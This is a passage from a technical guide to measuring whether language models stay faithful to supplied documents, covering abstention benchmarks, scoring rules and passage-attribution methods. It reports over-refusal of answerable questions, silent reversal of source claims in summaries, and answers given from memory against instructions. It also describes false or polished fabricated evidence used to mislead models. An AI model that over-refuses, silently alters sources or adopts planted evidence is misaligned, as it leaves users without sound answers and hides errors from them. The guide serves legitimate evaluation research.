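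Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied unedited documents that lacked the answer. They call a document *sufficient* if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so an evaluator can apply it without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels about sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

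Leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to memory, but they also found other causes. A yes/no question can be guessed correctly half the time, and a document may supply one of several facts the answer requires or clarify an ambiguous question. Some correct answers remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without documents. The rate also depends on the questions. On the 52 hand-labelled examples with insufficient documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right only 9.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.1%.

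Neither study reports how often a model handled both versions of the same question correctly. In the sufficient-context study, the two groups also contain different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap between them.

### The same question with and without the evidence

In October 2026, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, introduced PFaithBench, which pairs every question with a sufficient document and a minimally edited insufficient one. It has 3,344 pairs in four parts:

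- 1,000 questions that combine several facts, with one supporting passage replaced by an irrelevant one
- 762 questions about single Wikipedia passages, with the key fact removed or blurred
- 791 questions with true passages, edited in the same way
- the same 791 questions with passages that state something false, again with an edited version of each

A language model rewrote the passages for the last three parts. Two postgraduate students then discarded the 21% to 24% of rewrites that still supported an answer. The prompt tells models to use only the document and to say "I don't know" if it is insufficient.

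Let *y*⁺ be the response to the sufficient document and *y*⁻ the response to the insufficient one. Another language model labels each response as correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). The main measures are:

over-answering = P(*y*⁻ = C or W)

over-abstention = P(*y*⁺ = IDK)

memory leakage = P(*y*⁻ = C)

decision accuracy = P(*y*⁺ = C or W, and *y*⁻ = IDK)

strict accuracy = P(*y*⁺ = C, and *y*⁻ = IDK)

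One question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage dates compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852". The edited passage omits those words but keeps a list of court cases with their years, including 1925. These are some of the possible results:

| With the sufficient passage | With the edited passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | I don't know | Passes both accuracies |
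| 1925 | I don't know | Passes decision accuracy only |
| 1852 | 1852 | Over-answering and memory leakage |
| 1852 | 1925 | Over-answering without leakage |
| I don't know | I don't know | Over-abstention |

A test with only the sufficient passage would give full marks to the first, third and fourth rows, and a test with only the edited passage would give full marks to the first, second and last rows.

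### Most models answer too often

Zhang and colleagues report results for 39 models from seven families. They count a model with reasoning on and off as two, so there are 27 different models. The newest are from April 2026. All have open weights, so the results don't cover the best closed models. The table gives averages over the four parts, in percent.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
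|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 69.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 66.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32.1 | 5.6 | 62.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 | 64.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 |

On these averages, 34 of the 39 models over-answered more often than they over-abstained (the paper counts 35). Olmo-3-7B, the clearest exception, rarely answered without evidence but declined almost half of the questions it had the evidence to answer.

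Over-answering was most common when the documents lacked only one of the facts needed for the answer. Gemma-4-31B over-answered 38.8% of the questions that combine several facts, but no more than 20% in any other part of the benchmark. Its strict accuracy is low partly because one part uses false passages and requires the model to give the passage's false answer. Without that part, its average would be 65.2%.

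Newer models do somewhat better than those from the time of FaithEval. On PFaithBench, Gemma-2-27B, from 2024, abstained on 65.9% of insufficient documents, while Gemma-4-31B abstained on 77.0%. Their accuracy with sufficient documents was similar, at 74.3% and 76.5%.

Memory leakage accounts for only part of the over-answering. Averaged over its two reasoning settings, Qwen3.6-27B over-answered 42.2% of the time and matched the answer key 12.7% of the time, so about 70% of its unsupported answers were wrong according to the key.

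The leakage formula can also miss answers from memory. One false passage states that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan. Llama-3.3-70B answered "Catalan" when given that passage, but when the sentence about her language was removed, it answered "Spanish", reasoning from her birth in Havana. The paper presents this as leakage, but the formula doesn't count it because the expected answer for that passage is "Catalan". The passage still mentioned Havana, so the answer also came partly from the text.

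An evaluator can compare a leaked answer with the model's recorded context-free prior to help identify where the answer came from. If the model consistently gave the same answer in fresh conversations without a document, memory is a likely source. If it rarely did, the model more likely guessed or used a clue left in the text.

### Reasoning doesn't always make it worse

Over-answering rose with reasoning on in ten of the 12 models that PFaithBench includes in both settings, and it doubled in Qwen3.6-27B. It fell by one point in Qwen3.5-2B and by almost 15 points in Qwen3.5-9B, which had the best strict accuracy of all 39 with reasoning on. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 30.4% to 53.5%, so reasoning does not have a consistent effect on faithfulness, even within this family.

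The prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step before answering, even for models with their built-in reasoning mode off. The comparison is therefore between prompted reasoning with and without that mode.

Reasoning can have opposite effects on the same model in different tests. On PFaithBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's over-answering rate from 18.4% to 41.2%. On DeclineCraft, when the model had retrieved passages, reasoning raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.0% to 63.4%. The two tests measure different decisions, because DeclineCraft lets models answer from memory and uses questions that memory shouldn't be able to answer. When DeclineCraft supplied no documents, however, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and significantly raised it in none.

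Training may teach models to guess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens when training rewards right answers and treats an abstention as a mistake. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this kind of training with unanswerable maths problems and found that it could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models often express uncertainty while reasoning but still give a definite answer.

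Some evidence also favours reasoning. In *VirtueBench* (2026), which asks questions about long videos, GPT-5 was better than its non-reasoning counterpart, GPT-5-chat, at refusing to answer when the frames didn't show enough. Evaluators should therefore test the exact model and reasoning setting they plan to use.

### What training changes

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on different mixtures of sufficient and insufficient documents. When the document was insufficient, the reward was +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When it was sufficient, the reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The table shows the results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about single passages.

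| Share of training documents that were sufficient | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Memory leakage | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 0.8 | 65.1 |
| 50 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 73.4 |
| 75 | 34.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 59.7 |
| 100 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |

Training on more answering data raised over-answering, and training on more abstention data raised over-abstention. Penalising wrong answers as heavily as abstentions produced the same overall pattern. Leakage was nine times as high when the training mixture had only sufficient documents as when it was balanced, although the model is unlikely to have learned enough new facts to explain the increase. Leakage therefore depends on how willing a model is to answer, as well as on what it remembers.

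In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B apparently learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the evidence was there. The researchers trained it on sufficient documents from the multi-fact questions and insufficient ones from the single-passage questions. It then over-answered 63.4% of the multi-fact test questions and over-abstained on 61.7% of the single-passage ones. When they swapped the two sources, it over-abstained on 95.6% of the multi-fact questions and over-answered 83.2% of the single-passage ones.

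Training on both versions of each question worked much better. Strict accuracy rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on multi-fact questions, from 39.5% to 75.3% on single-passage ones, and from 45.1% to 76.0% on the true passages from a dataset not used in training. The same shortcut could mislead an evaluator whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. *DeclineCraft* reduces this risk by writing both kinds with the same procedure, using the model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording.

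A trained habit of abstaining may also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. Accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero when no test prompt included the instruction.

### How to score abstention

The skill score measures improvement towards the true answer, so a model can score higher by breaking an instruction to use only the document. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 40 of 100 questions but abstains on all 100 when it has no document. It then receives 100 documents that do not contain the answers, ignores the instruction, and gets those 40 right. Its normalised gain is 0.40, although the documents contributed no answers. A model that obeyed and abstained every time would have a gain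 of zero.

Joren and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when given no documents, but on only 18.6% when given them. Many of those documents did contain the answer, so much of the change was appropriate, but some of the additional answers may have come from memory, with the presence of a document prompting the model to answer.

Requiring a best guess when measuring the prior removes the false gain, but the score then penalises the obedient model for behaving correctly. Both models now start at 0.40. The model that answers from memory stays there and has a gain of zero, while the obedient model drops to 0 and has a gain of −0.67.

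For tasks that allow only the document, the evaluator should therefore calculate the skill over the prior only on sufficient documents, with a Brier error of 1 for each abstention. A separate score can then measure whether the model abstains at the right times:

abstention skill = P(*y*⁻ = IDK) − P(*y*⁺ = IDK) = 1 − over-answering − over-abstention

Meteorologists call this calculation, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, the *Peirce skill score*. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers, always abstains, or abstains at random scores 0 on average. On PFaithBench, Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.74 with reasoning on, Gemma-4-31B scores 0.70, and Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.12. Olmo-3-7B (0.39) and Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on (0.41) have similar scores but make opposite mistakes, so a report should also give both error rates.

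This score also shows when a model has a high rate of correct abstention because it refuses too much. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) edited passages to introduce flaws such as missing information and contradictions. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, so its abstention skill is below 0.36. On DeclineCraft with retrieved passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off had the highest rate of correct abstention, at 87.7%, compared with 83.3% for Gemma 4 31B. But Gemini declined 21.3% of the answerable questions and Gemma only 4.3%, so Gemma has the higher abstention skill, at 0.79 compared with 0.66.

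When answers from memory are acceptable, the evaluator can instead penalize wrong answers. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*k*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which beats abstaining only if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3, answering beats abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above 75%.

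The penalty can separate models with similar accuracy. In the study by Joren and colleagues, on the 63 hand-labelled questions with sufficient documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84.1% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.7%. Gemini answered 14.3% wrongly and Claude only 3.2%, because Claude abstained more often. With a penalty of 3, Gemini scores 0.41 points per question and Claude 0.76. The evaluator should choose the penalty before seeing the results, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

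## Test documents that are false and should be rejected

A model *over-trusts* a document when it would have answered correctly on its own but gives the document's false answer instead. This raises the context-following rate and lowers the skill score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and then gets a false document with every question. It adopts the false answer on 50 of the questions it knew and on all 40 that it didn't. Its context-following rate is 90%, but its accuracy drops from 60% to 10%, a normalised gain of −1.25. The *over-trust rate* includes only the 60 questions the model knew, so it is 50 out of 60, or 83%.

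The normalised gain can't be calculated on those 60 questions alone, because it divides by the model's errors and the model made none on them. The Brier version divides by errors that are often close to zero. For questions the model already knew, the evaluator should therefore report the over-trust rate and the log gain, and keep the skill score for the full set of questions.

### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how wrong a document can be before a model rejects it. They collected more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a text that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in the texts by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. A name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle, or the comical Blob Lawnface.

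The first three results columns cover cases where only the model's prior was right, and the last covers cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false one | Gave neither | Accepted a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
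| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct documents equally often, so a test with only correct documents would not have shown a difference between them. When the document was false, GPT-4o abandoned its own correct answer for the document's wrong one almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. The paper's summary table gives GPT-4o a "context bias" of only 30.4%, apparently because the rate is calculated over all cases, including those with correct documents.

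Models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched when the document gave the correct dose or 45 mg, which is dangerous but looked plausible.

Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their prior answer. For every 10-point rise in that answer's probability, this rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. GPT-4 followed the document less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgment than when the prompt demanded strict adherence to the text.

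Wu and colleagues used this link to correct the answers. They compared the model's answer without the document to its answer with it, and kept the more probable one. Answers given with a document generally had higher probabilities, so the comparison used percentile ranks instead of raw probabilities. This cut GPT-4o's over-trust rate from about 61% to 21%, but the share of cases in which it kept a wrong prior despite a correct document rose from 4% to 17%.

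A model with a high over-trust rate can still be more accurate with documents than without them. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of all the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. If false documents never helped it, its accuracy with them would be about 15%. By the break-even formula, documents would then improve its overall accuracy if more than 40% of them were correct. For Claude Opus, the threshold would be about 29%. The document was wrong in about half of the cases behind ClashEval's summary scores. Wu and colleagues note that their dataset contains more errors than ordinary use would, so its scores don't show how often models would go wrong in practice.

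### What newer tests have found

Documents can also mislead when they are true but don't apply to the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares these with false ones. Suppose the question is what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. The false statement gives the 2016 figure as the 2015 one, while the inapplicable statement correctly gives it as the figure for 2016. Both point to the same wrong option.

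The researchers tested six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 32 billion parameters and reasoning turned off. The table shows how often the models chose that wrong option on questions they had answered correctly without a document.

| Misleading statement | On its own | After a correct statement | Before a correct statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |
| True but inapplicable | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

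A correct statement almost removed the effect of the inapplicable one, but a false statement placed first still misled the models more than a third of the time. An evaluator who always puts the correct document first would miss most of the false statement's effect.

Some of the measured over-trust came from lucky guesses. In a check on 200 questions, the false statement misled models on 71% of those they had answered correctly once. When Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders, the rate fell to 55–58%. This is another reason to sample the prior more than once.

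When asked separately whether the statements applied, the models recognised only 62.4% of the inapplicable ones. Even when they recognised that a statement did not apply, they chose its answer 20.3% of the time. Models in the proposed-answer experiments similarly adopted solutions they had judged invalid.

Instructing models to answer only from applicable documents helped little with false documents. If the only document is false but fits the question, following the instruction means giving the false answer, which models did 69.4% of the time. When a correct and a false statement contradicted each other, the instruction required models to abstain, which they did 44.5% of the time. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when models were given only a correct statement.

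In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models repeated the planted false answer in 59.6% of the cases they answered and gave the right answer in 4.3%. Some of these errors may reflect ignorance rather than over-trust, because the baseline was the models' accuracy with the correct passage, which doesn't show whether they could answer without it.

Larger and newer models still over-trust false evidence, at least in video. *VisualTrust* (2026) put false claims on screen and measured how often models abandoned answers they had got right without the claims. The rates ranged from 23.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 52.7%. Seed 2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost equally accurate without a claim, at 93.4% and 92.5%, but they abandoned 46.8% and 26.5% of their correct answers when shown one. In a sample of responses from three models, the reasoning cited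 the claim as evidence in 75% to 100% of those that switched and 4% to 5% of those that stayed correct.

The quality of the false evidence also makes a large difference. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write false claims based on news articles, then draft, review and rewrite supporting evidence until it contained no obvious contradictions. GPT-5 rated its belief in the most subtle claims at 1.94 out of 5 without evidence and 3.91 with it. With evidence from an earlier method that lacked this polishing, the rating was 1.72. Someone testing GPT-5 only with crude fabrications would have concluded that it resisted false evidence. However, human experts judged 89.5% of the polished evidence credible, so a careful reader without another source might also have believed it.

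Letting a model check a claim may help it reject false ones more than a warning label does. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item, for which it could have no prior. Claude adopted a wrong code from a plain record in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record carried labels that included "unchecked". In a separate run, Claude had a tool that returned the correct code. It used the tool every time and adopted none of the 96 wrong codes. That run also had different instructions, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

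### Clinical trials of impossible treatments

In all these tests, the false answer is at least the right kind of answer, such as a dose or a date. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would also accept absurd or dangerous evidence. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 clinical questions that medical experts had answered in systematic reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with an average of about two reports of randomised trials.

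GPT-5-mini replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports, leaving everything else unchanged. Each question got four versions:

- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real medicine that usually treats something else, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

The researchers added "toxic dose" to the names of substances whose overdose can kill. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic versions, which left 809 altered items.

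Nine models chose between "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain" in one format and answered freely in another. The models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, two sizes of Llama 3.1, two versions of OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model. All date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the best models of December 2026.

Without the trial reports, models were more often uncertain about the replaced treatments than about the real ones. The reports nearly removed that difference, and models then mostly gave the conclusion the original trials supported, whether the treatment was a real drug, a made-up word or a poison. Mo and colleagues also measured the probabilities OLMo-3-7B-Instruct assigned to the four answers before it wrote anything. Adding the reports concentrated the probability on one answer and left almost none on "uncertain".

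Telling models to act as experienced clinicians made no difference. Another prompt told them to be sceptical, to question whether claims were plausible, and to lean toward "uncertain" if they were not. With this prompt, for every model, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was about as insensitive to the replacement as models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

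In their written reasoning, the models rarely recognised explicitly that the treatment was implausible, and they almost never did when given the trial reports. In one exception, a model objected that nobody would use cocaine in antiretroviral therapy and questioned the article's reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the reasoning by whether it showed this recognition, and agreed with human labels on 90% of a sample of 70.

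More often, responses showed some sign that the item was odd but reinterpreted it as something plausible. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Such reinterpretations often appeared in more than 80% of responses about everyday objects when no trial reports were supplied, but were much less common when the reports were included. For toxic substances with trial reports, up to 80% of responses showed no sign of recognizing that anything was odd. One response about a ladder planned to subtract the standard group's percentage from the "ladder" group's.

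Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity suggests how its ordinary knowledge loses influence. Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity to tell treatments from everyday objects, then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in an altered trial report. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster a treatment. Random trial sentences with "toaster" inserted didn't have this effect. The result covers one word in one small model, so it is an illustration more than a general finding.

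The researchers also tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash warned the model about implausible evidence. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and then saw that answer next to the reports. With both remedies, the models' reasoning showed more awareness of the problem and their uncertainty rose slightly, but they still tended to follow the evidence.

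### Should a model report the evidence or question it?

Whether these results show a failure depends on what the user asked for. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model asked to summarise a source should report it as written, even if it is wrong. A tool that extracts facts from clinical notes, for example, should keep a symptom the patient reported even if it conflicts with medical knowledge. If the tool silently corrects the note, the reader can no longer judge the source.

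One test used 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with models' priors. All the models with the usual safety and preference training summarised the conflicting version less faithfully. With the plain summary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It summarised 66.7% of the conflicting documents acceptably, 32.3 percentage points less than for the documents that agreed with its priors.

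Silently reversing a document's claim is a more serious failure than refusing, because readers can see a refusal but can't detect a reversal from the summary alone. On documents about safety and social bias, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. A version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed it 46.9% of the time.

Mo and colleagues argue that a healthcare provider would question improbable evidence, and that people might want a model to do the same. They don't propose a rule for every case, and they accept that following the supplied text is usually desirable. But they object that the models they tested seem to follow it no matter how improbable it is.

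The two positions overlap. Zahraei and colleagues defend faithful reporting only when a model is asked what a source says. They think a model should intervene when it is asked for advice, such as whether to drink bleach. They also count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim accurately and adds a separate disclaimer. A model that reported the heroin trial's result and then warned that the report must be wrong would therefore satisfy both positions.

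Instructions can accidentally rule out an accurate summary with a disclaimer. Zahraei and colleagues tried a prompt that demanded faithfulness and forbade any added knowledge, opinion or judgment. On one group of sensitive documents, Gemma-3 12B's rate of acceptable summaries fell by 26.3 points, because the model had often been adding disclaimers to accurate summaries.

MedCounterFact's questions are more like requests to report what studies found than requests for advice. A typical question begins "Given these studies" and names the substituted treatment. Asking whether the studies found a higher cure rate with heroin already presents heroin as the treatment, so the false premise is in the question as well as the documents. "Higher" may be an accurate answer to that question. The definition of "uncertain" also covers weak or missing evidence, and no option let a model say that it considered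 a strong-looking trial absurd.

The experiment does show that plausibility hardly affected the models' answers and that they seldom warned about dangerous treatments. The results under the sceptical prompt are the strongest evidence of a fault, because that prompt asked models to treat implausible claims as uncertain. The invented words are a useful control. Relying on a trial of "blirbex" would be reasonable, because a new drug's name can look just as strange, but a model that responds the same way to mustard gas isn't using what it knows about mustard gas.

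The experiment can't show whether a model would advise a patient to take the substance, or whether the documents would have been enough without the premise in the question. It also doesn't measure over-trust in the strict sense, because no trial has established the right answer for a toaster. To settle these points, an evaluator could name the treatment only in the documents and ask separately what the trials found and what the model advises. They should score the accuracy of the report separately from whether the model gave a warning.

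### A user's claim against a document's

False information can also come from the user, and a model may then have to weigh the user's claim, a document's claim and its own knowledge. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 27 models and model variants from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. It used matching claims for users and documents, so that mainly the stated source differed.

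The averages across models show that a document's claim was both more welcome and harder to resist:

| Source of the claim | Keeps a right answer when the claim is wrong | Adopts a right claim when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User | 41% | 87% |
| Document | 31% | 90% |

The researchers also fitted a regression to estimate how much a correct claim from each source raised the odds of a right answer. The document's claim had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. In the Llama family, models without post-training relied more on users, while instruction-tuned models relied more on documents. The preference nearly disappeared when the claims were longer and mentioned details of the question, which suggests that how convincing a text is can matter more than its stated source.

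A document's apparent authority has a similar effect in medicine. Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a study in The Lancet Digital Health in which researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. In one note, the recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts.

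Instructions changed how well models resisted wrong claims. With reasoning on and a neutral instruction, Qwen3-8B kept 45% of its right answers when the user made a wrong claim. Telling it to use only its own knowledge raised this to 57%, and telling it to use only the user's claim lowered it to 33%.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims. After this training, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off kept 67% of its right answers when shown wrong claims, up from 18%. But it adopted 65% of the right claims that could have corrected it, down from 92%.

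That trade is worthwhile only if the sources are wrong often enough. Before training, the model's accuracy was 96.7% with correct claims and 10.7% with wrong ones. Afterward, it was 89.6% and 51.7%. If half the claims were correct, the trained model would average 71% and the original 54%. If more than about 85% were correct, the original would do better, because wrong claims would be too rare for the trained model's gains on them to offset its losses on correct ones.

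## Find which passages the answer depends on

Most of the tests so far treat the supplied text as a single document. Real systems often supply several passages at once, and an evaluator may want to know which of them an answer depends on. The usual *faithfulness score* doesn't show this. To calculate it, a person or another model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the supplied text:

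faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

A claim that the model recalled from training will pass a check for whether the text supports it if the text happens to agree. Suppose a model reads a page about the Eiffel Tower and makes three claims, all of which the page supports. The evaluator removes the sentence that supports each claim, then puts it back with the fact changed.

| Claim | Probability with the sentence | Without it | Answer after changing the fact |
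|---|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1889, although the page now gives 1893 |
| It is 330 metres tall | 0.99 | 0.90 | 325 metres, as on the page |
| It closed for 11 days last winter | 0.95 | 0.02 | 14 days, as on the page |

The faithfulness score is 3/3, but the model needed the page only for the third claim. It could probably have given the height without the page, though it used the page's figure when that differed from the one learned in training. It gave the opening date from training even when the page contradicted it. Removing a sentence shows whether the model needed it, and changing a fact shows whether the model follows the page or its training when they conflict.

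CoPE, a framework from Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, also measures support. It breaks a response into *n* short factual sentences and uses a classifier to count those that follow from the supplied text. The contextual-knowledge score is

CK = 100 × supported sentences / *n*

Anything not attributed to the supplied text counts as parametric knowledge, including new inferences. Six models from 2024 and 2025 wrote about Wikipedia topics using up to 50 supplied sentences. In English, most levelled off at scores of 70 to 75, while the reasoning models o3 and Qwen3 235B reached only about 55. The models had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the response came from the supplied text.

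A side experiment on 20 topics gives better evidence. Tao and colleagues swapped names in the supplied sentences to make them false, so that remembered facts would no longer match the text. GPT-4o's score fell only from 72.1 to 69.4, which suggests that most of its supported sentences came from the text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 76.3 to 65.0. It may have relied more on memory, or detected the errors and avoided repeating them.

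### Remove a passage

A leave-one-out test measures how much an answer depends on each passage:

1. Record the model's answer with all the passages present.
2. Remove one passage.
3. Measure the probability the model now gives to the same answer, without letting it write a new one.
4. Put the passage back and repeat with the next.

Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, do this with individual claims taken from the retrieved documents. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and a set of claims *C*, the contribution of claim *cᵢ* is

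Δᵢ = *f*(*a* | *q*, *C*) − *f*(*a* | *q*, *C* without *cᵢ*)

Here *f* is the model's confidence in the answer, calculated as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its *T* tokens:

*f* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*)

Dividing Δᵢ by the model's confidence when it has all the claims gives the claim's relative contribution. If removing a claim lowers confidence from 0.50 to 0.45, Δᵢ is 0.05 and the relative contribution is 10%. A negative value means the claim made the answer less probable.

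In the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered 1,412 questions about natural hazards, using five research abstracts per question. Removing one claim lowered confidence by an average of 1.3% to 1.7%, and the largest drops were between 6% and 10%. These figures look small partly because the geometric mean spreads a change over the whole answer. If removing a claim makes one token in a 100-token answer a hundred times less probable, *f* falls by only 4.5%. To test a particular date or name, the evaluator should measure the probability of those tokens alone.

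GPT-4o and Gemini don't return the probabilities this test needs, so Shomee and colleagues had smaller open models score the finished answers. The scores therefore measure each claim's effect on a model that didn't write the answer. Scores from Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models correlated with one another at about 0.8 to 0.9, but had almost no correlation with scores from Gemma 2 9B or Ministral 8B. When the original model's probabilities aren't available, it may be safer to sample its answers with and without the passage and count how often the key fact changes.

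### Remove every copy

Removing one passage understates how much the model uses it when another passage contains the same fact. Suppose two passages give the same delivery date. The model gives the correct date a probability of 0.95 with both passages, 0.94 with either one, and 0.10 with neither. Removing either passage lowers the probability by only 0.01, so neither seems to matter, but removing both lowers it by 0.85.

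In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in long documents with charts and tables. One report gave the same survey figure, 92% of voters, in four places. The researchers first covered only the place the benchmark listed as a fact's source, then every copy they had found. The table shows how many of the answers that were correct with nothing covered stayed correct.

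| Model | Listed source covered | Every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of these answers survived the first test but not the second. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, and all come from questions with known copies. Some answers survived the second test because the fact remained visible in a figure or logo, so this test still misses some dependence.

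Copies are common enough to affect ordinary evaluations. Yuan and colleagues found copies for 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. Claude did the original annotation, and two people who checked a sample found that it had missed some copies.

The remedy is to group passages that state the same fact and remove the whole group. In an automatic version, a model wrote down the fact, searched for similar passages, and grouped those that established the fact on their own. For three models, this closed 78% of the accuracy gap between covering one source and covering every annotated copy. Covering every block with a matching number or phrase lowered accuracy at least as much, but it covered three times the area, and only about a quarter of the extra blocks were real copies.

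An evaluator who wants a score for each passage can use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages a passage's effect over all combinations of the other passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies it to retrieved documents. In the delivery example, each passage raises the probability by 0.84 on its own and by 0.01 when the other is already present, so each gets (0.84 + 0.01)/2 = 0.425. The two scores add up to the full increase of 0.85. The amount of computation grows quickly, because five passages have 32 combinations and 20 have more than a million.

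ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs less computation because it removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the changes in the answer's probability. It also splits credit between copies of a passage. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, the listed source got about a third of its usual score when a copy was present. A low score can therefore mean that a passage was useless or that another passage contained the same fact. Removing every copy still doesn't show which one the model used.

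### Change one fact

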